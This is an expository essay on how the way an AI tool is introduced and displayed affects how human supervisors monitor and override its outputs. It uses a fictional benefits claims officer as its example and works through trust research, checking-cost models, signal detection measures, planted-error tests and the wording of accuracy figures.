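# How the presentation of an AI tool affects the way people monitor and override it

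## What supervisors do with an AI tool's output, and what presentation can change

Many organisations show an AI tool's output to a person before it takes effect. A doctor reads a suggested diagnosis, a signaller watches software set routes for trains, and a benefits officer sees a recommendation about a payment. That person can accept, change or reject the output, and the organisation relies on them to catch the tool's mistakes. How well this works depends partly on the tool and partly on how people have come to know it, including what a manager said about its accuracy, what colleagues think of it and how its output looks on the screen. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues point out in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (2025) that two people can form quite different views of the same system when one goes by first-hand experience and the other by a certification label.

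A fictional claims officer in an American county office reviews food-benefit payments. Software reads each case file, flags payments that look wrong and proposes a corrected amount. She is the *supervisor*, the person who sees the tool's output and can accept, change or reject it before any money moves. Before she starts, her manager tells her that about one recommendation in ten is wrong and that she should take care with self-employed households. This briefing is the *introduction*, meaning whatever supervisors hear about a tool before they use it, such as accuracy figures, warnings and instructions. The introduction is one kind of *trust framing*, which is any information or design that indicates to supervisors how far to trust a tool without changing how good its outputs are. Other kinds include the tool's reputation in the office and a green tick beside a recommendation.

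When she opens a flagged case, she can look through the pay slips and add up the income herself. This is *monitoring*, which means looking at the output and the evidence behind it closely enough to notice an error. She *relies* on the tool if she lets the proposed amount stand, and *overrides* it if her final decision differs. *Over-reliance* means accepting outputs that are wrong, and is measured as the share of wrong outputs accepted. *Under-reliance* means overriding outputs that are right, and is measured as the share of right outputs overridden.

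Two officers supervising an AI tool may override it equally often, even though one does a much worse job. *Discrimination* is how well a supervisor tells the tool's wrong outputs from its right ones, while the *override threshold* is how much doubt the supervisor needs before overriding. An officer who overrides at the slightest doubt catches more errors but also overrides more correct recommendations, without being any better at telling them apart. Nobody in the office knows in advance which live recommendations are wrong, so the manager may insert a *planted error*, a known wrong output, to test whether the officers catch it.

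*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates human review of cases flagged by software in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, the American food-benefit scheme. In its central case, the software flags 80% of the errors it can detect, 80% of its flags point to real errors, and the reviewer corrects 80% of those. Out of 100 detectable errors, 64 are corrected, and the reviewer also works through 20 false flags. If the reviewer's success rate falls to 60%, a programme that reviews only flagged cases reaches the simulation's target in 17 jurisdictions, the same number as if the software's detection rate falls to 60% instead. These rates are assumptions, not measurements, but on this count a less effective reviewer does as much damage as a weaker tool.

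### Trust and reliance

In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on trust between people and machines, Lee and See (2004) define *trust* as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to it. They distinguish this attitude from reliance, which is a behaviour. The distinction comes from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, who hold that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but not do so because there is no time to engage it or engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

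People can rely on automation too much or too little. After the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See describe trust as *calibrated* when it matches what the automation can do. They also describe its *specificity*, the degree to which it attaches to a particular function or situation, which matters a good deal for anybody who writes an introduction. "One in ten is wrong" sets a general level of trust. The warning about self-employed households makes trust more specific, because it gives the officer grounds for treating some outputs differently from others.

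Hoff and Bashir (2015), in a review also titled *Trust in automation*, examined 127 studies and sorted the sources of variation in trust into three layers. *Dispositional* trust is a person's fairly stable, general tendency to trust automation. *Trust in automated vehicles*, which uses the same scheme, lists age, culture and personality among the influences on it. *Situational* trust varies with circumstances such as the difficulty of the task, the surroundings and the person's confidence. *Learned* trust comes from knowledge of the system, and Hoff and Bashir divide it into two kinds. *Trust Calibration in IDEs* (2024), which applies their model to programmers' coding assistants, explains that initial learned trust rests on what people know beforehand, including the brand's reputation and experience with similar systems, while dynamic learned trust develops as they use the tool.

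An introduction directly affects initial learned trust. It can do little about the officer's disposition, and it does not shorten her queue, though the manager who gives the introduction might. It affects dynamic learned trust indirectly. In the model, initial trust shapes how people first use a tool, which shapes the results they get, and those results then affect their trust. *More Than a Feeling* studied people becoming familiar with an unknown robot and found a pattern that fits this order, in which people's general propensity to trust automation influenced their initial learned trust and, through it, the trust they formed during the interaction.

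An introduction to a tool can address any of the three bases of trust that Lee and See name. *Performance* is what the automation does and how reliably, *process* is how it works, and *purpose* is what its designers meant it for. The officer's accuracy figure concerns performance, while a sentence saying that the tool compares declared income with payroll records would concern process. Words alone can be enough to create trust of a given kind. In an experiment by Muir and Moray that Lee and See report, operators who read a description of the automation's purpose began with a high level of trust based on purpose. Another experiment in their review, by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller, showed an effect on behaviour. People usually respond more slowly to warnings once they have met false alarms, but gossip that false alarms were rarer than they really were counteracted the slowdown, even though the alarm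 system was no more reliable than before.

### Wrong recommendations and missing ones

An officer makes an *error of commission* when she follows a wrong output, such as a proposal to cut a household's payment because the tool counted one pay slip twice. She makes an *error of omission* when she misses a problem the tool did not flag, such as an out-of-date rent figure. Both are over-reliance if "no flag" counts as an output, but they need different remedies. Checking flagged cases more carefully will prevent the wrongful cut but will not correct the rent figure. In the food-benefit simulation, even software that catches every error it can detect misses other types of error. The simulation's combined programme adds ordinary review, so it can also find errors in unflagged cases.

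The way an AI tool is introduced can draw supervisors' attention to one kind of error more than another. Telling them that some flags are false gives them a reason to check flags more carefully, but not to open files that have no flags.

Two terms describe how supervisors come to make these errors. *Automation bias* is the tendency to favour an automated recommendation over contrary evidence or one's own judgement; *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) defines it similarly. An officer shows automation bias if she adds up the pay slips, sees that her total contradicts the tool's figure, and enters the tool's figure anyway. *Complacency* is checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. An officer who never opens the pay slips may be complacent. Complacency can lead to errors of commission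 as well as omission, because someone who never opens the file can also accept a false flag. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) lists both kinds of error among the results of complacency, along with late responses.

The word "warrant" in that definition matters because a supervisor who seldom checks a tool may be using her time sensibly if the tool is almost never wrong and its errors do little harm. Merritt and colleagues note that some researchers infer complacency only when an error has slipped through, which makes the concept partly circular, and that others compare the observed rate of monitoring with an optimal rate. The comparison is the better test, but it requires some idea of the optimal rate.

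### From framing to override

How an AI tool is presented changes what the officer expects of it, which changes how much she trusts it and so how closely she checks its output. What she finds when she checks changes whether she overrides it. The effect of presentation can stop at any of these steps.

The introduction may not change what the officer expects of the tool, because she skims it or believes her colleagues instead of her manager. According to Schlicker and colleagues, a cue affects a person's assessment of a system only if the person notices it and uses it. Even if the officer's expectations change, her trust may not change much. Lee and See hold that trust depends partly on feeling, and that feeling influences analysis more strongly than the reverse. An officer whom the tool once embarrassed in front of a claimant may accept that its error rate is 2% and still distrust it.

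Trust and checking are less closely linked than one might expect. Lee and See report that when Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman tested their questionnaire on potential for complacency with automation of constant reliability, people with high scores detected more failures than people with low scores, 53.4% against 18.7%. A likely reason is that the questionnaire asked largely about trust in automated devices such as cash machines. Merritt and colleagues wrote new items about monitoring and gave them to 475 online respondents. Attitudes toward monitoring had a correlation of magnitude 0.42 with how often respondents thought they would check a system in a set of scenarios. None of the other scales, including propensity to trust machines, was significantly related to it. Because these answers concern hypothetical behaviour, they are better evidence for the distinction between trust and checking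 than for any particular size of effect.

Circumstances can also lead people to rely on a tool they don't trust. Schlicker and colleagues observe that people under time pressure may appear to trust a system when they have no time to do otherwise, and that people who do trust a system may still do the task themselves if they see a high risk in delegating it. A manager who sees an officer accept forty recommendations in a row cannot tell from this whether she trusts the tool or is hurrying to finish work.

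In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) watched experienced British rail signallers for 90 minutes as they supervised software that sets routes for trains. Signallers commonly intervene by disabling the software on a stretch of track or setting a route before it does. The observers recorded monitoring, intervening, planning, communicating and quiet time, and noted whether a signaller who was monitoring sat up or sat back. Signallers at very similar workstations behaved quite differently. Groups that differed in how much they intervened, or in how much time they spent on other things, also differed on some dimensions of reported trust, but not all. The strongest dimension was understanding of the automation, whereas laboratory studies usually find that reliability and competence are strongest. The study doesn't establish whether trust affected the signallers' behaviour,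 since a signaller who keeps having to step in may trust the software less for that reason.

Checking need not lead to the right override. The officer may read the pay slips and not see the problem, or see it and feel too unsure to depart from the tool. The total number of overrides can also hide differences in how well people judge. Pearson and colleagues asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real or synthetic, with guidance that supposedly came from an AI or from humans and was correct only half the time. The supposed source made no significant difference to how often people agreed with the guidance, which averaged 48.4 faces for the AI and 46.9 for the humans. But among those who had AI guidance, people with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. Trust in humans had no such association in the human-guidance group. The study measured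 attitudes and did not change them, so it does not establish that praising an AI tool would make anyone's judgement worse.

### When a check pays

A simple rule helps to locate the effect of framing. It is an illustration, and nobody need suppose that officers do this sum in their heads. A check pays when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the believed chance that the output is wrong, *q* is the chance that a check catches the error, *L* is the loss avoided by catching it, and *c* is the effort of checking. Both *L* and *c* are measured in minutes of work. In a hypothetical example, an uncaught error takes 50 minutes to fix later, and a check catches 80% of errors. Each check takes 2 minutes on a normal day and the equivalent of 5 when the queue is long.

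| Believed error rate | Cost of a check | Expected gain from a check | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 minutes | 4 minutes | Yes |
| 6% | 2 minutes | 2.4 minutes | Yes |
| 2% | 2 minutes | 0.8 minutes | No |
| 10% | 5 minutes (heavy load) | 4 minutes | No |

The break-even belief is *c* divided by *q* × *L*, which is 5% on a normal day and 12.5% under heavy load. On a normal day, an introduction that lowers the officer's estimate from 10% to 6% therefore changes her trust but not her checking, while a further drop to 4% makes her stop. Under heavy load, a warning that raises her estimate from 2% to 10% doesn't make her check, even though she believes it, because she has no time to act on it.

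In practice people also decide how long to check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models this choice. Below a certain error rate, which the paper writes as *q*† (its *q* is the error rate, not the chance of catching an error), checking does not pay at all. Above it, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate:

checking time = κ × ln(error rate / *q*†)

The constant κ expresses how time-consuming checking is. In the paper's example, κ is 5 minutes, repairing a defect takes 10 minutes, a missed defect causes a loss of 600, and *q*† is about 0.85%. If the tool is wrong 10% of the time, a worker who knows this checks each output for about 12 minutes, after which 0.85% of all outputs still contain a defect. As the tool improves, well-informed workers spend less time checking, so this share stays at 0.85% as long as the tool's error rate is above that level.

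If the worker wrongly believes that the same tool errs 5% of the time, the formula has her check for about three and a half minutes less, and twice as many defects get through, about 1.7%. If an enthusiastic introduction convinces her that the rate is below 0.85%, she stops checking and all 10% get through. In this model, the share of defects that get through is inversely proportional to the error rate she believes, until she stops checking. Beyond that point, lowering her estimate further has no effect.

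Framing mainly changes *p*, the officer's estimate of the chance that the tool is wrong, without changing how often it is wrong. A headline accuracy figure shifts *p* for every case. The warning about self-employed households raises it only for those households, so if the warning is correct, the officer spends more time on the cases where the tool makes errors.

The interface mostly changes *c* and *q*. Showing the pay slips beside the proposed amount might cut a check from two minutes to one, which would lower the break-even belief from 5% to 2.5%. It can also change *p* from case to case, for instance by displaying a confidence score. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, argues that the work of checking may limit deployment more than the frequency of errors does. It recommends that buyers, who usually ask how accurate a tool is, ask vendors whether it can detect its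 own errors and whether a reader can trace its citations.

However, *q* and *c* are not independent. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) lets the cost of verification rise with the share *s* of errors that the worker detects, since she finds the obvious errors first and the rest require recomputation, outside sources or an expert's advice. Under one of its cost functions, *s* + *s*²/2, finding the second half of the errors costs 40% more than finding the first half. An officer told to "check thoroughly" therefore has to look for the harder errors too, and she spends that time whether or not she finds any.

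Expertise changes *q* most. An experienced officer notices that a part-time cleaner is unlikely to earn the income on the screen, and does so quickly, so her *c* is also lower. She may also hold a different *p*, because she can compare the tool's record with her own.

The task determines *L* and much of *c*. *The Checking Problem* contrasts extracting fields from documents, where checking an output takes far less effort than producing it, with judgement-heavy work, where checking takes nearly as much effort as deciding. Even if people review every output, a tool can be worth using for extraction, but not for judgement-heavy work. Workload also affects *c*, because time spent checking one file is taken from the next. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) bases a theory of trust on the cost of checking. It models a game between users and AI developers and defines trust as reduced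 monitoring. A trusting user checks every round until the developer has behaved safely a set number of times in a row, and then checks only occasionally. In the model, safe and widely used systems last only if checking costs users little enough that they can still do it occasionally, and if penalties for unsafe behaviour exceed the extra cost of safety. An observer can measure trust defined this way, but the definition excludes the case in the table where belief changes and checking does not, which is a reason to keep the attitude and the behaviour separate.

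The value of a check also depends on who bears the loss *L*. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* gives the worker and the institution separate utilities, so they can disagree about whether a check is worth making. Of the 50 minutes lost to an uncaught error, perhaps only 20 fall on the officer and the rest on the appeals team. A check then saves her an expected 1.6 minutes but takes her 2. Even if she fully believes the manager's one-in-ten warning, she has no reason of her own to open the pay slips.

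## How to tell whether supervisors monitor and override well

An officer who believes a warning about the tool can correctly tell her manager how often it is wrong and still not open the pay slips. To judge whether an introduction works, the manager also needs to know what officers do with the tool's outputs. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure that. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments in which people made decisions with an AI's advice. Thirteen reported over-reliance, eight reported under-reliance, and eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

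### Trust questionnaires

The easiest way to measure trust is to ask people about it. Some questionnaires have many items, but Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, asked people a single question after each decision: how much they trusted the AI to help them, on a scale from 0 to 10. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, asked about trust and distrust separately. They argue that a person can have both, for instance someone who uses a tool willingly but double-checks parts of its output. A single trust score cannot distinguish that person from someone who accepts everything.

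How much people say they trust an AI partly predicts how they use it. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested 208 online participants, who were given eight claims to check. Each claim came with an AI's verdict, the AI's stated certainty and two evidence documents, and half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants chose between using the verdict and doing more research. Those who trusted the AI more used its verdict more often (a correlation of 0.43) and were less likely to name the evidence as a basis for their decision (−0.29). Trust therefore accounts for about 18% of the variation in using the verdict and 8% of the variation in naming the evidence (the squares of the correlations).

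Participants answered the trust questions after the last claim, so some may have trusted the AI because they had found it useful, not the other way round. The paper also reports a negative correlation between trust and agreement with the AI within each of its three experimental groups. This is hard to reconcile with the positive overall correlation of 0.43, because the groups did not differ noticeably in either trust or agreement. The negative signs look like a mistake, but the inconsistency is a reason to treat the 0.43 with some caution.

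Srinivasan and Thomason report much higher correlations. They gave 30 problems each to lay people, who answered science questions, and to doctors, who made diagnoses. For each problem, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, gave a final answer, learned which was correct and then rated their trust. When the AI disagreed with a participant's first answer, the trust rating from the previous problem correlated at 0.80 to 0.95 with switching to the AI's answer, at 0.50 to 0.78 with over-reliance and at −0.74 to −0.90 with under-reliance. However, Srinivasan and Thomason pooled all decisions made at the same trust level and correlated the trust levels with the average for each level, which removes most of the scatter between people. A manager could not predict one officer's overrides from her trust rating nearly as accurately as these correlations suggest.

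When the doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses, against 8% when trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, against 40% otherwise. Higher trust went with more acceptance of both right and wrong diagnoses, so a high trust score does not show that a supervisor accepts the right ones. Managers also can't easily infer trust from behaviour. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the record of each interaction and could not reliably identify the moments when it was high or low.

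### Evidence opened and time spent

Software can log whether an officer opens the pay slips and how long she keeps them open. This measures monitoring more directly than a questionnaire does, but she may open a document without noticing what is wrong in it. In the fact-checking experiment, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim and only three never opened any, yet participants still followed 36% of the AI's wrong verdicts. Among participants who saw no written explanation of the verdict, 83% opened everything, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw one, but all three groups followed the AI about equally often.

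People also open evidence less often when it is harder to reach. Warren and colleagues placed the documents one click away, next to the claim. In earlier studies they cite, where the evidence was in outside sources, only 10% to 28% of people followed the links.

Time per case is harder to interpret. A short look may mean that the supervisor is careless or knows where the errors usually are. Supervisors can also change what they override without changing how they search. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, analysed an experiment in which 31 airport security officers inspected images of bags, sometimes with normal instructions and sometimes with instructions to call a bag suspicious more readily. Eye-tracking indicated that the instruction to be more suspicious changed how the officers judged what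 they saw, but not how well they searched.

### Acceptance and override rates

Most offices can easily count how often supervisors accept or override an output, but that count alone is weak evidence of how well they monitor and override the tool. In a made-up example, two groups of officers each review 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are right. Each output states only whether a payment is correct, so overriding a wrong output always gives the right decision. Group A has heard that the tool is reliable, and accepts 60 of the 100 wrong outputs and 873 of the 900 right ones. Group B has heard a warning about the tool, and accepts 40 of the wrong outputs and 828 of the right ones.

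Group A therefore overrides 67 outputs, or 6.7%, and group B overrides 132, or 13.2%. A manager who sees only these rates can't tell which group does better, or whether either does well. Somebody who overrode 67 outputs at random would have the same rate as group A, but would catch only about 7 errors and override about 60 correct outputs. The override rate also depends on how often the tool errs. If an update cut the tool's error rate to 2% and group A kept the same habits, the group's override rate would drop to 3.7%, which a manager might mistake for growing complacency.

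Over-reliance (the share of wrong outputs that people accept) and under-reliance (the share of right outputs that they override) are more useful because they treat wrong and right outputs separately. Over-reliance is 60% in group A and 40% in group B, while under-reliance is 3% in group A and 8% in group B. A manager needs both figures, since an officer who overrides everything has no over-reliance. Calculating them requires knowing which outputs were right, and for live cases that usually means an audit.

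Even these figures mix two situations. When an officer accepts a wrong output, the tool may have misled her, or she may have made the same mistake without it. To separate the two, researchers ask people for an answer before they see the AI's. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures that use it. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people who were wrong at first switch to a correct AI answer. *Relative self-reliance* is how often people who were right at first keep their answer when the AI's answer is wrong. Twenty of the 22 experiments in their review collected a first answer. That works in a laboratory, but requiring an officer who normally sees the flag first to judge each case beforehand changes her job, and may well make her check more carefully.

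For numerical estimates, researchers can use the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose an officer first estimates a household's monthly income at $1,800, the tool estimates $2,000, and she settles on $1,900. The weight is 0.5 because she moved halfway to the tool's figure. It would be 0 if she had kept her first estimate and 1 if she had adopted the tool's. The weight doesn't show whether she was right to move, since it is 0.5 whether the true income is $1,800 or $2,000. It is undefined when her first estimate matches the tool's, and when the two are close, a small change in her final estimate changes the weight a lot.

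### Discrimination and the override threshold

Group B catches more errors than group A and also spoils more right outputs. Researchers can use signal detection theory to find out whether group B judges better or merely overrides more. The theory treats a wrong output as a signal that the supervisor tries to pick out from noise. Every output raises some doubt, and she overrides when her doubt passes her threshold. Wrong outputs raise more doubt on average, but some right outputs look dubious and some wrong ones look fine.

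Let *H* be the share of wrong outputs that supervisors override and *F* the share of right outputs that they override. Discrimination, *d*′, and the threshold, *c*, are then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.4) is about −0.25. A higher *d*′ means better discrimination, and a higher *c* means more reluctance to override. In group A, *H* is 0.40 and *F* is 0.03, so *d*′ is −0.25 + 1.88, or about 1.63, and *c* is about 1.07. In group B, *H* is 0.60 and *F* is 0.08, so *d*′ is about 1.66 and *c* is about 0.58. On this measure, the warning lowered the threshold for overriding and left discrimination almost unchanged.

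Whether the lower threshold is an improvement depends on what the mistakes cost. As *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains, the best threshold in signal detection theory is the one with the highest expected payoff. Suppose an uncaught AI error costs 10 and a wrongly overridden right output costs 1. With those costs, the best threshold is

best *c* = ln[(900 × 1) / (100 × 10)] / *d*′

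For a *d*′ of 1.65 this comes to about −0.06, well below the threshold of either group.

| | Errors caught (of 100) | Right outputs overridden (of 900) | Final accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 0 | 90.0% | 1,000 |
| Group A | 40 | 27 | 91.3% | 627 |
| Group B | 60 | 72 | 88.8% | 472 |
| Best threshold, same discrimination | 81 | 201 | 78.0% | 388 |

Group B has lower final accuracy than group A, and lower even than someone who accepts everything, but its mistakes cost less overall than theirs. Its cost stays below group A's as long as an uncaught error costs more than 2.25 times as much as a wrong override. A manager who reports only final accuracy in effect assumes that the two mistakes cost the same.

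The claim that the warning did not affect discrimination is less secure than it looks. With 100 wrong outputs per group, a real difference in *d*′ of about 0.4 could go unnoticed. The formula for *d*′ also assumes that doubt varies as much among wrong outputs as among right ones. In the airport experiment this assumption failed, and *d*′ fell when the officers were readier to call a bag suspicious, although their ability presumably had not changed. Sterchi and colleagues recommend that researchers also calculate another measure,

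*d*ₐ = √(2 / (1 + *s*²)) × [*z*(*H*) − *s* × *z*(*F*)]

where *s* is the spread of doubt among ordinary cases divided by the spread among cases with a signal. They found that *d*ₐ stayed constant with an *s* of 0.6, and a second experiment with 124 officers put *s* at 0.5. If 0.6 also applied to the benefits office, *d*ₐ would be about 1.06 for group A and 1.33 for group B, and the same figures would suggest that the warning had improved discrimination. An office can settle the matter by having officers rate how sure they are of each decision, because the ratings show how *H* and *F* change together as the threshold moves.

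Discrimination is often much weaker than in the example. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When the AI contradicted people's own judgement, they adopted its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. In other words, they overrode 80% of wrong outputs and 66% of right ones, which corresponds to a *d*′ of only about 0.43. (Berger and colleagues count following correct advice as a hit, so in their paper a positive *c* means reluctance to accept advice, the reverse of its meaning here.)

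Their datasets also differ in what would have improved people's decisions. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was right 87% of the time and people on their own 51%, so people would have done better by accepting more of its advice. In another, on whether book reviews were positive or negative, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. People's threshold for accepting advice was already close to neutral in that dataset. Berger and colleagues calculate that only a large improvement in discrimination would have made the advice as useful as their alternative, in which a person and an AI judge independently and a second person settles any disagreement.

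Peters and Scharlau instead use *d*′ to measure how well people classify images, first alone and then with an AI's advice, and they compare the change for right and wrong advice. Ideally, right advice raises *d*′ and wrong advice does not lower it. Among their 131 participants, right advice raised the average *d*′ from 0.95 to 2.46, and wrong advice lowered it to 0.28. Acceptance rates can miss differences that *d*′ reveals. Participants told to be sceptical accepted 76.8% of the advice and the others 77.8%, but right advice improved the sceptical group's *d*′ slightly less.

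### Losses from relying too much and from relying in the wrong cases

Signal detection theory does not show how much better supervisors could have done with the information they had. To measure this, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly. It defines a person's *reliance level* as how often she goes with the AI when her own judgement differs from it. Cases of agreement don't count, because she has nothing to choose between.

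Suppose an officer and the tool disagree on 100 cases. Fifty concern households with ordinary wages, where the tool is right 90% of the time, and 50 concern self-employed households, where it is right 30% of the time. Always following the tool gives 60 right decisions, and always following the officer gives 40. The higher of these, 60, is the *baseline*. An ideal decision-maker follows the tool in the wage cases and the officer in the self-employment cases, and gets 45 + 35 = 80 right. This is the *benchmark*.

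The officer follows the tool in 40 of the wage cases and 20 of the self-employed ones. If she chooses at random within each group, she can expect 64 right decisions. Her reliance level is 60%, while the ideal is 50%. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the tool 60 times would do so in all 50 wage cases and 10 self-employed cases, and would get 76 right. The officer therefore gets 4 fewer decisions right because she follows the tool too often (80 − 76), and 12 fewer because she follows it in the wrong cases (76 − 64). Guo and colleagues call these the *reliance loss* and the *discrimination loss*, and express each as a share of the gap between benchmark and baseline, here 20 decisions. Her reliance loss is 20% and her discrimination loss is 60%.

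The split helps a manager decide what to say when introducing the tool. A general warning that only made this officer follow the tool less often could recover at most 4 decisions. To recover the other 12, she would need to know which households the tool gets wrong.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission test questions with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to improve results because they made people over-rely on the AI. People did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of their shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions. In the hotel-review experiment, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker would barely have improved on always following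 it. Such an experiment can reveal little about good supervision.

Guo and colleagues use "over-reliance" to mean following a tool more often than is ideal, which is different from accepting a large share of its wrong outputs. Someone can follow a tool too rarely overall and still accept many of its errors. Guo and colleagues' method also requires the supervisor's own first judgement, and its benchmark, the performance of an ideal decision-maker, is hard to estimate when every case is unique. If analysts calculate the benchmark from the same cases they use to evaluate people, they set it too high, because they assume the ideal decision-maker would know about coincidences in those cases. Guo and colleagues used this high estimate but checked their conclusions against a more cautious one.

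### Testing an introduction with planted errors

With a good tool, an audit may take months to find enough wrong outputs to measure over-reliance, which is a reason to plant some. Airports likewise see few real bombs and guns, and many use *threat image projection*, software that inserts a pre-recorded X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the security officer reports it. Many countries require the system, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). At many airports, EU regulation requires officers who fall below a minimum hit rate to take further training and pass a test before they resume screening. At the airport in the study, officers caught 88% of the projected threats.

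A benefits office could test two introductions in a similar way by randomly assigning officers to one or the other and then placing the same known errors among their live cases. Errors the tool has made in the past are better for this than invented ones. Some should be missing flags, since a test with only false flags cannot reveal errors of omission. Someone must also intercept the planted cases before they affect any payments.

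Planted errors measure *H* but not *F*. To measure *F*, the office also needs a sample of outputs that auditors have confirmed as right, so it can count how many of those the officers override. Without that sample, the office cannot tell whether an introduction that raised the hit rate improved officers' discrimination between right and wrong outputs or only lowered their threshold for overriding.

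The number of officers depends on the size of the effect. To detect a fall in over-reliance from 60% to 40%, with an 80% chance of finding it and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the office needs

*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6)]² / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 97

independent decisions on planted errors in each group. Decisions by the same officer are not independent, because a careful officer tends to be careful every time. The *intraclass correlation* expresses how alike one person's decisions are. If it is 0.2 and each officer meets 10 planted errors, the office must multiply 97 by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8, which makes about 272 decisions, or 28 officers per group.

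Planting more errors per officer does little to reduce the number of officers needed. With 20 errors each, the office still needs 24 officers per group. Detecting a smaller effect, such as a fall from 60% to 50%, takes about 109 officers per group with 10 planted errors each. A small office can roughly measure its over-reliance, but it is unlikely to learn which of two similar introductions works better.

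Small samples also make *d*′ hard to estimate. If an officer catches all 10 of her planted errors, *H* is 1 and *z*(*H*) is infinite. Peters and Scharlau avoid this by adding 0.5 to every count, which would turn 10 out of 10 into 10.5 out of 11. They also use a Bayesian model that accounts for the greater uncertainty in estimates based on wrong outputs, which people see less often than right ones.

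Planted errors can distort the behaviour they are supposed to measure, most obviously when supervisors recognise them. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 airport security officers rate 600 images with projected threats. The officers judged that 34% contained a visible artefact, such as a gun that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a weapon where no terrorist would hide it. The figure was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those in bags. People who learn to spot the fakes can score well without getting better at finding real weapons. An out-of-date case number could likewise show supervisors in the benefits office that a case was planted.

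Planting errors also makes them more common, and people detect a larger share of errors when errors are more common. Riz à Porta and colleagues list this effect among the purposes of threat image projection, along with giving officers feedback. It helps an airport, but in a test of how a tool was introduced, it can hide the effect that the office wants to measure. If an officer reviews 200 live cases and the tool errs in 10% of them, adding 10 planted errors raises the error rate she sees to about 14%. If the tool errs in only 1%, the same 10 errors raise the rate to almost 6%, nearly six times the true rate. She may reasonably conclude that the tool is worse than her manager said, and start to check more. Withholding feedback until the test is over reduces this problem but does not remove it, because she will notice some of the errors herself.

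Consequences for individual officers also distort the results. An officer who faces retraining if she misses too many planted errors can protect herself by overriding whenever she has the slightest doubt. She then catches more planted errors, but she also overrides correct assessments, which harms the households whose payments depend on them.

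## How to word accuracy figures and warnings

Whoever writes the introduction to a tool will probably want to say how accurate it is. A tool has several accuracy figures, and they can differ widely. Suppose the benefits office's software reads 1,000 case files, of which 50 contain a wrong payment. It flags 90% of the wrong payments (its *sensitivity*, or hit rate) and clears 90% of the correct ones (its *specificity*, or correct rejection rate).

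| | Payment is wrong | Payment is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| No flag | 5 | 855 | 860 |

The software is right about 900 of the 1,000 files, so its vendor can call it 90% accurate. But only 45 of its 140 flags (32%) are right, while 855 of its 860 all-clears (99.4%) are right. These two shares are its *positive predictive value* and *negative predictive value*. An officer needs them because she can see whether there is a flag and wants to know whether the payment is wrong. Sensitivity and specificity are less useful to her because they start from whether the payment is wrong, which she doesn't know. Overall accuracy is hard to interpret when errors are rare, since software that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate on these files.

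The manager could truthfully tell the officers that one output in ten is wrong. On a normal day, a check is worthwhile if the officer believes the chance of error is above 5%, so an officer who applied the one-in-ten figure to every file would check all 1,000. If she knew the predictive values, she would expect 68% of the flags but only 0.6% of the all-clears to be wrong, and would check only the 140 flags. Checking the other 860 files would take her nearly 29 hours and find about four errors. That would be worthwhile only if a missed error took more than about 430 minutes to fix, instead of the 50 minutes assumed earlier.

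### Which figure to give

Predictive values depend on the *base rate*, the share of all payments that are wrong. Bayes' theorem gives the relation:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

For the benefits software this is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or 32%. With other base rates, the same software would still be 90% accurate overall, but its flags would be much more or much less likely to be correct.

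| Payments that are wrong | Flags that are right | All-clears that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 32% | 99.4% |
| 20% | 69% | 97.3% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% |

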